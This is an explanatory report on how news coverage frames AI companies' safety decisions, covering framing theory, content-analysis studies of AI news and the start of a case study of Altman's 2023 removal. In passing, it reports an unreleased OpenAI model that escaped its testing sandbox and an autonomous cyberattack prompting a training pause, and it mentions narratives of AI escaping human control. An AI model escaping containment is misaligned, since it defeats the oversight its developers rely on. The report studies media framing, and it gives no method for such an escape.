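# How news coverage frames safety-motivated decisions at AI companies

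## What a news frame is, and the frames used for safety decisions

A news frame is a journalist's choice of which facts to stress in a report. That choice suggests what the problem is, who caused it and how readers should judge it. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now give safety as the reason for some of their largest decisions, such as holding back a new model or halting work on the next one. Reporters have described these decisions in very different ways.

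OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. TIME framed the news as a response to danger. The subheading of its article, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), described an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox (a closed testing environment) and a company that was moving resources towards safety. Axios used the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, and its opening sentence contrasted the pause with the stance of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were solid enough to carry on. Both headlines are consistent with the announcement, but someone who read only TIME's would think of a company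 responding to a risk, while someone who read only Axios's would think of a standoff between two companies in which one gave way.

### Selection, salience and omission

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a text need not do all four. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

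In Heath's headline and subheading, the problem is that a model got out of its test environment, the escape is also the cause of the pause, and the remedy is to slow down and work on safety. They leave the judgement to the reader. The Axios headline presents the problem as a standoff and offers no remedy, because a contest does not need one. Its verb, "blink", implies a judgement, since whoever blinks first in a staring contest loses.

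Entman considered omission as important as emphasis. He noted that American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war. Political elites were not arguing for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as newsworthy. A story about a delayed AI model can be true in every sentence and still leave out the test result behind the delay, or a rival's launch in the same week.

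A dissenting quotation does not undo a frame. The Axios reporters cited Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who thought the pause was a positive sign, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom and called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions). Entman distinguished scattering opposing facts through a story from challenging its dominant frame, and he expected most readers to come away with the dominant frame. He also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that the frame influenced anyone.

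### Agenda-setting and tone

Agenda-setting, an idea that Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced in 1972, holds that the more the media emphasize an issue, the more important audiences think it is. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) distinguish agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. If a hundred outlets lead with a training pause, AI safety may come to seem pressing however they tell the story. Framing works by connecting one idea to another. In Scheufele and Tewksbury's example, a news story links tax policy to unemployment, and readers then judge tax rates by their effect on jobs. Likewise, a reporter who links a pause to hacking invites readers to ask whether it will prevent hacking, and a reporter who links it to the company's coming share sale invites them to ask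 how it will affect the share price. The distinction between framing and agenda-setting is disputed. McCombs regards framing as a refined form of agenda-setting, in which the media make particular aspects of an issue more prominent.

Scholars also disagree about how much two versions of a story can differ and still count as different framings. Scheufele and Tewksbury object to comparing a story about financial risks with one about social consequences. They argue that such stories differ in content, and that a definition loose enough to include them would cover nearly all persuasion. De Vreese (2005), in *News framing*, defends the looser definition because few political questions can be reduced to identical scenarios in different words, and citizens encounter competing characterisations of a course of action. The TIME and Axios stories differ in both facts and wording, so only the looser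 definition covers them. But if readers of the two stories reached different opinions of OpenAI, nobody could tell whether the wording or the extra facts caused the difference.

Tone is simpler than a frame. It is whether a story is favourable or unfavourable to its subject, and it can vary while the frame stays the same. For example, "Lab wisely lets rival go first" and "Lab loses its nerve as rival surges on" are both about a contest. Entman complained that coders often add up positive and negative statements and treat the total as the meaning of the coverage, without asking which statements stand out. It is better to record both tone and frame. *Generic frames and tonality*, which mapped how Swiss outlets covered a polarising policy, found that coding tone alongside frames improved the analysis.

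### Frames that recur across subjects

De Vreese calls a frame issue-specific if it fits only one topic and generic if it turns up across many. A widely used generic set comes from Semetko and Valkenburg, in *Framing European Politics* (2000), who studied Dutch newspapers and television in the weeks around a European Union summit in Amsterdam in June 1997. Their coders answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each story, and the answers clustered into five frames:

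- Conflict: does the story reflect disagreement between parties, or does one side reproach another?
- Human interest: does it put a human face on the issue, or go into people's private lives?
- Economic consequences: does it mention losses, gains or costs?
- Morality: does it contain a moral message, or prescribe how people should behave?
- Responsibility: does it suggest that government caused the problem or could relieve it?

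Responsibility was the most common frame, averaging 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of conflict at 0.39. Morality averaged only 0.02. The responsibility scale would need rewriting for news about AI companies, because a high score means that the story assigned responsibility to the state.

Semetko and Valkenburg included "Does the story refer to winners and losers?" among their 20 questions as a measure of conflict, but the answers were only weakly related to the other conflict answers. The item's loading, a measure of how closely it follows the shared pattern, was 0.29, below the 0.50 they required, so they left it out of the scale. At least in Dutch political news that summer, reporting a quarrel was largely separate from reporting a contest.

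Researchers on election news have studied the contest frame on its own. The usual reference is *Spiral of Cynicism*, a 1997 book by Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson. De Vreese summarises their definition of strategic news in five features: it focuses on winning and losing; uses the language of war, games and competition; contains "performers, critics and audiences"; attends to a candidate's style and how others perceive it; and gives weight to polls. The word "standoff" in the Axios article would be enough for a coder to record the language of war as present.

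Later work split this frame in two. *The framing of politics as strategy and game* (Aalberg, Strömbäck and de Vreese, 2011) defines the game frame as covering who is winning, who is losing and what the public thinks of them, and the strategy frame as covering tactics and motives. One of its coding questions is whether a story deals with politicians' motives "other … than their sincere belief in the policies". The question closely fits news about AI safety if "politicians" is changed to "companies" and "the policies" to "the risk".

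### What companies decide, and what outsiders can check

A company *delays* a model when it puts off launching one it has built or nearly built. In a *limited release*, it gives the model to selected users, or in stages, before or instead of the public. A *training pause* comes earlier and stops some of the work that makes a model more capable. A company can also *refuse a use*, by telling a customer that it will not supply its model for some purpose, or *change its leadership* in a dispute partly about safety. A company can take several of these steps at once. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, and that OpenAI was also pausing some work.

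These count as safety decisions because of the reasons the companies give, which outsiders can seldom check. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI had defined "critical", run the evaluations and kept the model, so reporters had no independent way to test the finding. Spending is no easier to verify. OpenAI described the cost of its new safeguards as great. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing for the company's investigation of one hacking incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but adds that the real total cannot be known from outside.

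The same announcement can have several explanations. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁) relayed online commenters' doubts. Some asked what evidence users could see that the safeguards were in place. Others suspected marketing, and one wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a template for laboratories whose training runs had gone badly. Liu observed that outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run. Even a sincere company may be unable to prove its case. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of these efforts would depend partly on how hard alignment is to verify internally.

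Some decisions have more witnesses than others. A customer the company turned down knows what it refused and can contradict its account, and a dismissed executive can talk to reporters. When a company never releases a model, the only witnesses are its employees.

The reporter must therefore either pass on the company's motive or supply another. Political reporters faced this choice earlier. Aalberg and colleagues describe how, as campaigns became more professional, journalists came to see uncovering the strategy behind the message as their job. This protected them from being "spun" and let them look independent without taking sides on policy. The political scientist John Zaller called one result the "rule of product substitution": the harder a campaign tries to control what journalists report, the harder journalists try to report something else. Tactics also take fewer resources to cover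 than the substance of a complex policy. A company's statement about its own unreleased model is tightly controlled and technically difficult, so the same pressures probably act on technology reporters, though this is an inference from election coverage.

Companies compete over the frame too. OpenAI's chief executive told Heath, on the Sources podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", a direct answer to anyone telling the story as a race. Axios noted that the leading AI companies had also settled on the "more anodyne" word "pacing". Such word choices can matter a good deal because, as Entman wrote, once a term is widely accepted, people who use a different one risk losing credibility. Writers occasionally make clear that their frame is one of several, as Albergotti (2026) did by opening *OpenAI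 needs to hit pause*, a column for the news site Semafor, with "One way to look at".

### Five working categories

The categories below differ mainly in the motive the writer attributes to the company. They are this report's own, not an established scale. The sample headlines are invented and all describe the same fictional event, in which a company called Larkfield postpones a model after internal tests.

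| Frame | Test question for a coder | Sample headline |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence | Does the writer explain the decision by the risk the company cites, and treat it as a reasonable response? | "Larkfield holds back model after it fails security tests" |
| Factional | Does the writer explain the decision as one camp, inside the company or the industry, beating another? | "Larkfield's safety team wins battle over launch date" |
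| Ideology | Does the writer explain the decision by the beliefs or politics of the people who made it, and not by the risk? | "The doomsday creed behind Larkfield's delay" |
| Marketing | Does the writer suggest that the decision is publicity, or a way to make the product look powerful? | "'Too dangerous to launch' is Larkfield's best advert yet" |
| Race | Does the writer organise the story around who is ahead, who gains or who gives way? | "Larkfield's delay hands rivals the lead" |

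A coder answers each question separately, so one article can have several frames. Aalberg and colleagues prefer yes-or-no questions because coders usually agree on them more often, and they give extra weight to the headline and opening when deciding which frame dominates. By those rules, the race frame dominates the Axios article, and the prudence frame is present through Toner and Freedman. Cailian Press (财联社), a Chinese financial news service, opened its article *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) by calling OpenAI's announcement the latest fashion in American AI circles for showing off powerful models. It then explained the new safeguards at length and quite soberly. The opening is enough for a coder to answer yes to the question about the marketing frame.

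Race and factional stories are easy to confuse, but competitors in a race want the same thing, while the factional frame needs two camps that want different things, such as a safety team and a sales team. The race category is based on the game or strategy frame from election research, except that the coder marks marketing instead when the suspected motive is publicity.

Plain news reports are harder to classify by frame. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) attributed the safety motive to the company and never itself called the pause reasonable. But it tied the pause to a real attack and offered no competing motive. If omission is part of a frame, as Entman held, that is enough to code the article as using the prudence frame, though a second coder could fairly disagree.

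Such disagreements matter because De Vreese, following Cappella and Jamieson, requires that coders can reliably tell a frame from others and that people besides the researcher recognise it. He also repeats James Hertog and Douglas McLeod's complaint that researchers devise a new set of frames for every study, which makes the results impossible to compare. Decades of election research support the race frame, but the other four have not been tested for reliability. A label applied to a single article is best treated as an interpretation that others can dispute. The five frames also leave out stories in which a critic accepts the danger and thinks the company did far too little about it. The coder should answer no to every question for such a story.

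## What content analyses of AI news have measured

In content analysis, researchers code texts by written rules so that another coder can repeat the count. They have applied it to hundreds of thousands of articles about AI, mostly to find out whether coverage is hopeful or fearful and which risks it mentions. Only a few have looked at how people argue about whether to develop AI faster or more slowly, or at how reporters cover a company's decision to release a model or hold it back.

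### How a content analysis works

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined whether leading American newspapers were hyping AI in the year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The sample, drawn from a news database, was 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Each article had AI as a main subject and discussed it in the title or first paragraph.

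Their unit of analysis, the piece of text that receives a label, was the whole article, while other researchers label sentences, quotations or headlines. The study's codebook, the written rules for coders, had 40 variables, including whether an article mentioned benefits or costs of AI, whom it cited, and whether it dealt with the past, present or future. Coders recorded a cost whether the article presented it as certain or only possible, so "AI may destroy jobs" counted the same as "AI has destroyed jobs".

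Three graduate students did the coding after practising with one of the researchers. The researchers checked the coding's reliability by comparing the students' answers on part of the sample.

Counting how often coders agree is not enough, because some agreement is luck. Suppose two coders read 100 headlines, decide whether each one uses the race frame, and agree on 80. If each coder says yes to half the headlines, they would agree on about 50 by guessing. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond that:

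kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Many researchers would consider 0.60 too low for firm conclusions.

Rare frames are harder to code reliably. Suppose each coder finds the frame in only 10 of the 100 headlines, and they again agree on 80. If they guessed at those rates, both would say yes 1% of the time and both would say no 81% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. All 80 headlines they agreed on were ones in which neither coder found the frame. This is a risk in coding news about safety decisions, where some frames, such as ideology, may appear in only a few articles.

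Vicsek and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle more than two coders. Their scores were generally above 0.80, a common standard for good reliability. Coders can reach a high score by consistently applying a poor rule.

### What automated coding adds and loses

Researchers use software to analyze samples too large to read by hand. One common tool is the topic model, which finds groups of words that occur in similar contexts. The researcher then names each group. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses topic models built from 371,312 newspaper articles published between January 2018 and June 2024, and from about 1.4 million Twitter posts.

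One of the study's newspaper topics, labelled "OpenAI", has "openai", "ousted" and "altman" as its three nearest words. The board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 had evidently become part of how newspapers wrote about the company. But the word list cannot show whether they presented it as prudence or as a fight between factions. Single words can also mislead. "Slowdown" appears next to "uschina" and "geopolitical" in a topic about China's rise, where it probably has little to do with pausing AI development. The main models also used only the text within two sentences of a search term such as "chatbot", an average of 84 words from articles that averaged 789. This could easily exclude a headline or opening that set the frame without using a search term.

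Frame semantics can show who is warning whom about what, which a topic model cannot do. A "frame" here is much smaller than a news frame. It is the scene that a word brings to mind, together with the roles in it. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes a Warning frame, with the artists as speaker and the use of AI images as topic. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used software to label 49,120 sentences this way. But they processed only sentences that mention AI by name, so they missed those that refer to it only as "it".

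A language model can read the whole article and apply a codebook. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o in two studies of the harms that news articles attribute to AI. The model summarised the harms in each article, then sorted the summaries into categories. The researchers compared its choices with those of human coders using the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of items belonging in a category that the model found) and precision (the share of items it put there that belonged). A perfect F1 is 1. In the six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, GPT-4o sorted harms into seven categories and scored 0.90. In the 27-country study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, it used about 30 narrower categories. It scored 0.60 even after the researchers merged these into broader ones.

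The human coders in the 27-country study agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97, so the categories were clear to people. The researchers reported results only for the six broad categories in which GPT-4o's recall was at least 0.70. In some categories, its precision was in the low to mid sixties in percentage terms, meaning that the human coders disagreed with more than a third of its assignments to those categories. The researchers reviewed the errors and judged most to be defensible alternatives, but they considered about 15% of all the items plainly wrong.

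Newer models would probably do better, but a good score with one codebook is weak evidence of how a model will perform with another. Judging whether a writer doubts a company's motive is probably harder than recognising a story about privacy, and anyone who automates that judgement would first need to test it against human coders.

### Slowing down as a subject of debate

Anthis and colleagues come closest to treating slower development as a question of framing. Besides building topic models, they held 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They concluded that people disagree about three main questions: how to build AI (by writing rules or by letting systems learn from data), what it is (a tool or something more like a colleague), and whether to slow or speed up its development.

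Interviewees who focused on risks, such as racial bias or the concentration of power, tended to want caution or regulation. Those who focused on benefits, or thought that ethics was not their concern, tended to favour faster development. Few discussed benefits and risks together. Some resisted moral questions without having weighed the risks. One, called Richard in the paper, said in 2021, "I think I already have my ethics covered." Another, Sergio, described switching off completely at words like "catastrophic". A company that explains a delay in such words may lose some of its audience before it presents the evidence.

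The evidence for this debate comes mainly from interviews, not from counts of articles on each side. The researchers found their interviewees through events on LinkedIn. Half lived in the United States, and all spoke English. One researcher coded all the interviews, which the team defends as normal in sociology, warning that requiring reliability scores can distort interpretive research. That position is reasonable, but with only one coder, nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same three debates.

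They suggest that a message loses detail as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" can reach investors as "Superintelligence is coming", and encourage the race that the speaker wanted to stop. Their example is Altman, who has described Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI down, as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Similarly, a report that a company is withholding a dangerous model also advertises the model's power.

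Second, a familiar frame spares people from having to make an argument. Someone who wants to dismiss talk of powerful AI can call it a Silicon Valley "marketing ploy", and the scandal at Theranos, a start-up that exaggerated what its technology could do, has made that charge easier to believe. If so, the marketing frame is available before a company has announced anything. Anthis and colleagues suggest both mechanisms as plausible but did not measure either.

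Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues divide the debate more finely. In a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they describe four narratives about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), which the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises:

- Existential risk: future AI could escape human control, perhaps with catastrophic results.
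- Effective accelerationism: AI should develop rapidly, because the problems it can solve outweigh its minimal risks.
- Immediate societal risks: the harms that matter are current ones, such as deepfakes and damage to the environment, and not speculative long-term ones.
- Balanced risks: governance should deal with both existential and immediate dangers.

These are views of AI in general, and they do not determine how a writer will explain a particular delay. Someone who fears extinction might call a two-week pause prudent or far too short. Someone who cares most about deepfakes might suspect that a company talks about future catastrophes to distract from present harms, which would be a marketing frame. An accelerationist might blame the developers' ideology or complain that a rival will now get ahead. A researcher coding articles would therefore need to record the narrative and the frame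 separately.

Some news coverage has presented AI as inevitable, whereas a debate about slowing down assumes that slowing down is possible. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen found this message repeatedly in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. They call it "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will transform society whatever anyone does, though nobody knows how. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and all three described power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Magalhães argues that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people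 who call for radical resistance.

If readers absorb that message, a company's pause can only look like a delay or a chance for someone else to get there first. This is an inference, since Magalhães and Smit studied coverage of AI in general, not pauses. But it suggests that the race frame comes so easily partly because it fits the outcome readers already expect.

### How newspapers cover a release decision

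In *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* (2025), Paris, Guo and Moon studied news coverage of companies' decisions about whether to make their AI models "open". A company makes a model open by publishing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The company cannot undo publication, and users can remove the safeguards. Safety is therefore one of the reasons companies give for keeping a model closed, along with ethics and profit.

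The researchers collected 223 articles published between January 2020 and March 2025: 65 from Le Monde, 54 from China Daily, 45 from The Wall Street Journal, 32 from The New York Times, 22 from The Washington Post and 5 from USA Today. About two thirds (147) mentioned at least one way openness could benefit society, such as faster innovation or easier inspection. Only 71 mentioned a risk to society, such as disinformation or help with making weapons, and 59 mentioned a benefit to the company, such as winning market share.

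Paris and colleagues also recorded whether the newspapers presented each of these points as fact or as somebody's opinion. Of 136 passages about risks to society, 64% presented the risk as an opinion or a matter of dispute, compared with 38% of the 108 passages about benefits to the company. Claims that openness makes AI safer appeared as opinion even more often, in 87% of cases.

Reporters have good reason to attribute contested claims about safety, and a company's commercial interest may be easier to establish. But if they write about delays in the same way, they will quote the company's safety reason and state its commercial reason as background. Readers could then be more confident of the commercial reason, even if the reporter never questioned the safety one. This difference in attribution is the closest these studies come to measuring how reporters treat a company's motives.

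Safety was seldom the main subject. Paris and colleagues sorted the articles by main topic and found 94 about a company or its new model, 43 about governance and ethics, 31 about markets and competition, and 25 about security and safety. Of the 30 articles that dealt entirely with openness, 18 focused on a company or model, six on competition, six on governance, and none on safety. Some articles openly framed AI development as a race. An opinion piece in USA Today warned that the American government would risk "ceding space to China and others" if it suppressed open models.

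The newspapers also tended to treat models as either open or closed, though a company can publish the weights but not the training data, give access only to researchers, or forbid certain uses. Few articles mentioned these intermediate options, and the people they quoted rarely did either. When a company published some models and kept others closed, its commitment to openness came into question. Le Monde even described GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as open in one article and closed in another. Reporters used to these two categories may struggle to classify limited releases, which fall between them.

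The newspapers behind these averages differed widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 on 20 January 2025, and 79 of the 223 articles appeared in the little more than two months that followed. That period accounts for 65% of China Daily's articles but only 14% of The Washington Post's. China Daily consistently favoured openness and never mentioned a debate about it. A different end date, or a sample without China Daily, would have produced different totals.

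One author did all the coding, using reflexive thematic analysis, which relies on the analyst's judgement and does not aim for agreement between coders. The study counted what companies gain by opening their models but had no matching category for what they gain by keeping them closed, so it cannot show how often reporters suspected a commercial motive when a company withheld a model on safety grounds.

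### Hype, caution or alarm

Studies of AI news in general seem to contradict one another. Vicsek and colleagues found that coverage was cautious. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of their 208 articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37%, but most articles contained no grand promises. Disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations was more common than hype. About 90% of the articles dealt mainly with the present, only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses.

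Ryazanov and colleagues found more alarm in AI news coverage after ChatGPT's launch. They compared 5,846 articles from 18 free news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. The number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month, and the share with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The Warning frame became three times as common relative to other frames.

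*Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report for the European Parliament by Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, used software to rate the tone of 293,729 articles from mainstream online media around the world. Positive articles were the largest group throughout the period from January 2022 to July 2025, and fewer than 30% of articles were negative.

| Study | Texts | Period | Measure | Result |
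|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | Students judged whole articles | Somewhat more benefit than cost, little hype |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, 18 free sites based in the US, UK and India | May 2022 to May 2023 | Software labelled sentences that mention AI | More danger and warning after ChatGPT |
| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | 293,729 articles, mainstream media worldwide | January 2022 to July 2025 | Software rated the tone of each article | Mostly positive, under 30% negative |

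Timing explains only part of the conflict. The sample of Vicsek and colleagues ended five months before ChatGPT appeared, so coverage may have been cautious then and become more alarmed afterwards. But Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues found optimism in the same months in which Ryazanov and colleagues found alarm.

That difference probably comes from what they measured. Many of the positive headlines in the European report were about start-ups receiving investment or awards. An article about a promising start-up that includes a paragraph on fraud would count as positive in overall tone and also as having a danger frame, so both figures can be correct.

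The measured rise in danger framing also depends on the unit of analysis. Articles mentioned AI an average of 11.8 times after ChatGPT's release, up from 8.8 before, so each had more chances to include at least one danger frame. Measuring danger frames as a share of all frames avoids this problem, and that share rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 sentences that contained danger frames. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% according to one annotator and from 31% to 67.5% according to the other. The software had already linked these sentences to danger, so the percentages don't describe AI news as a whole. The annotators agreed on more than 75% of the sentences, which is not especially high, but each independently found that the share roughly doubled.

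Some of the alarm may have come from the people journalists quoted. Forms of the verb "to warn" triggered almost all the Warning frames, and frames for statements and for leaders also became more common. Accurate reporting will contain more warnings if well-known people issue more of them.

The word "hype" is also ambiguous. Vicsek and colleagues used it only for very positive expectations. They acknowledged "doomsday hype", which combines high expectations of AI's abilities with an emphasis on catastrophe, but left it out of their definition because existential risk was so rare in their sample. Under their codebook, a story about a model too dangerous to release would count as a cost of AI, while a critic using the marketing frame would call it hype.

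Results also depend on which outlets a study samples. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated 58% of the articles they sampled from The Wall Street Journal but only 29% of those from The Washington Post. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription sites, including The Washington Post and The New York Times. Allaham and colleagues could not collect most of the articles they had found, partly because of paywalls. These last two studies therefore describe news that is free to read, while Vicsek and colleagues describe newspapers that policymakers are more likely to read.

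### Who speaks, and which risks get attention

Tone varied even more with the people cited. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether an article quoted anyone with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who were developing it:

| People cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
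| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake, or nobody at all | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This does not prove that developers persuade reporters to be optimistic, since a reporter who plans a story about a useful product will call its makers, and one who plans a story about harm will call somebody else. Reporters can also add criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in The New York Times still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

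Safety announcements do not fit this pattern neatly. The company is often the only source, which would predict a favourable story, but it is also describing a danger. A story that relied entirely on the company might make the model seem frightening while flattering the company, and a single score for tone would miss this. Articles that cited former employees of technology companies were more critical than average, with 56% of the 32 articles emphasising costs. This may matter when a dispute about safety ends in dismissals or resignations.

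The two studies by Allaham and colleagues, which cover January 2022 to October 2024, measured which AI dangers news articles mention. In the 27-country study, 16,312 articles described at least one harm or risk. Of these, 50.6% mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks and threats to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Although coverage may have become more alarmed after ChatGPT, only 7.24% (about 1,180 articles) mentioned existential risks, including loss of control over AI. That is under 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers collected.

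Most articles about AI do not mention the danger that a model could help hackers or escape control. A company that holds back a model for either reason is therefore citing a danger far less familiar to readers than job losses or discrimination.

In the six-country study, news coverage emphasized different harms in different countries. Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles that reported harms and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious actors appeared in 38.6% of Australian articles and 31.1% of American ones.

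For the United States, the researchers also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing outlets, but the two groups often described different kinds of misuse. Right-wing outlets described government attempts to "make AI woke" or "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets described AI that could "push far-right agenda on social media" or "elevate extremist content". Some of these phrases may be GPT-4o's paraphrases rather than the outlets' own words, because it summarised the articles before the researchers analysed them.

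Stories about the safety and failures of AI systems contained no such politicised language, but left-wing and right-wing outlets emphasised different dangers. Left-wing outlets tended to write about systems that do not work well enough, such as a chatbot with "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-wing outlets wrote more about systems that work too well and might "annihilate" humankind. In the 27-country study, right-wing outlets also mentioned existential risk more often, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. These differences suggest that the same announcement of a delay could confirm one reader's worry that the product is faulty and another's that it is dangerous.

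Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, examined whom The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal held responsible for causing and solving ethical problems with generative AI. Articles attributed responsibility at the level of society more often than to individuals, and discussed effects on society and the economy more than effects on politics or culture. Responsibility is relevant to coverage of safety decisions because a company that delays a model is claiming to solve a problem that it may also have caused. Coders could record whether a story credits the company for the solution, blames it for the problem, or does both.

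### What nobody has counted

None of these studies coded how journalists covered a company's own safety decision, such as a delay, a pause or a refusal, though a study that did may exist elsewhere. Paris and colleagues came closest, but they studied arguments about openness, not how people received a particular company's safety reason. The most recent articles in the samples date from July 2025, so none of the studies covers the decisions of 2026.

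The studies therefore cannot show what share of stories about a delay use the prudence frame or whether the race frame is more common. They also cannot show whether business outlets suspect marketing more often than general newspapers do, whether headlines are harsher than the articles under them, or whether reporters have become more suspicious since 2019.

Coverage of AI in general is not a safe guide to the answers either. The Wall Street Journal's articles were favourable partly because they emphasised economic benefits. A pause postpones those benefits, so a newspaper that covers AI favourably might still criticise one. Automated ratings of tone can also mislead, because an article that praises a company for stopping work after a cyberattack is full of words like "attack", "danger" and "escape", and software might well rate it as negative.

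Shared categories would make future studies easier to compare. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) proposes four for news about emerging technologies: how articles conceptualise the technology, how new it seems, what using it is like, and how they evaluate it. These suit news about a technology, but none covers what a company decided or why.

A study of safety decisions would need a different design. Researchers could choose several announcements, collect every article about each from a fixed list of outlets over the same number of days, and have at least two coders answer the same questions about the headline and the full text. They would have to report reliability separately for each frame, because coders might agree easily on the race frame but hardly at all on the ideology frame. They would also need a large sample. If 5% of articles use the marketing frame,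 100 articles will contain about five examples, too few to test whether coders can recognise it or to compare outlets. Without such a study, researchers can only read articles about a delay side by side, which can show that a frame was present but not how common it was.

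## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him the following week. Many reporters attributed the dismissal to a fight over AI safety, although the board had not given safety as its reason. Usually a company names a risk and journalists decide how much to believe it, but here they had to work out the motive themselves. Testimony from 2024 to 2026 makes it possible to check their guesses.

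### From the dismissal to the return

OpenAI's commercial business answered to a nonprofit board whose task was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can reason as well as a person, benefits humanity. The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors who owned no shares, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the independent directors signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November, as Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

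- **Friday 17 November.** The board announced the dismissal and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours.
- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors and some employees pressed for Altman's return.
- **Sunday 19 November.** The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.
- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. By mid-afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, as the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Sutskever apologised for his part and signed it too.
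- **Tuesday 21 November.** The board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, two new directors joined him, and the new board agreed to an investigation.

In *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), the board said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no example. The word "safety" appears twice in the announcement, both times where it describes Murati's job. On Sunday the board added that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company.

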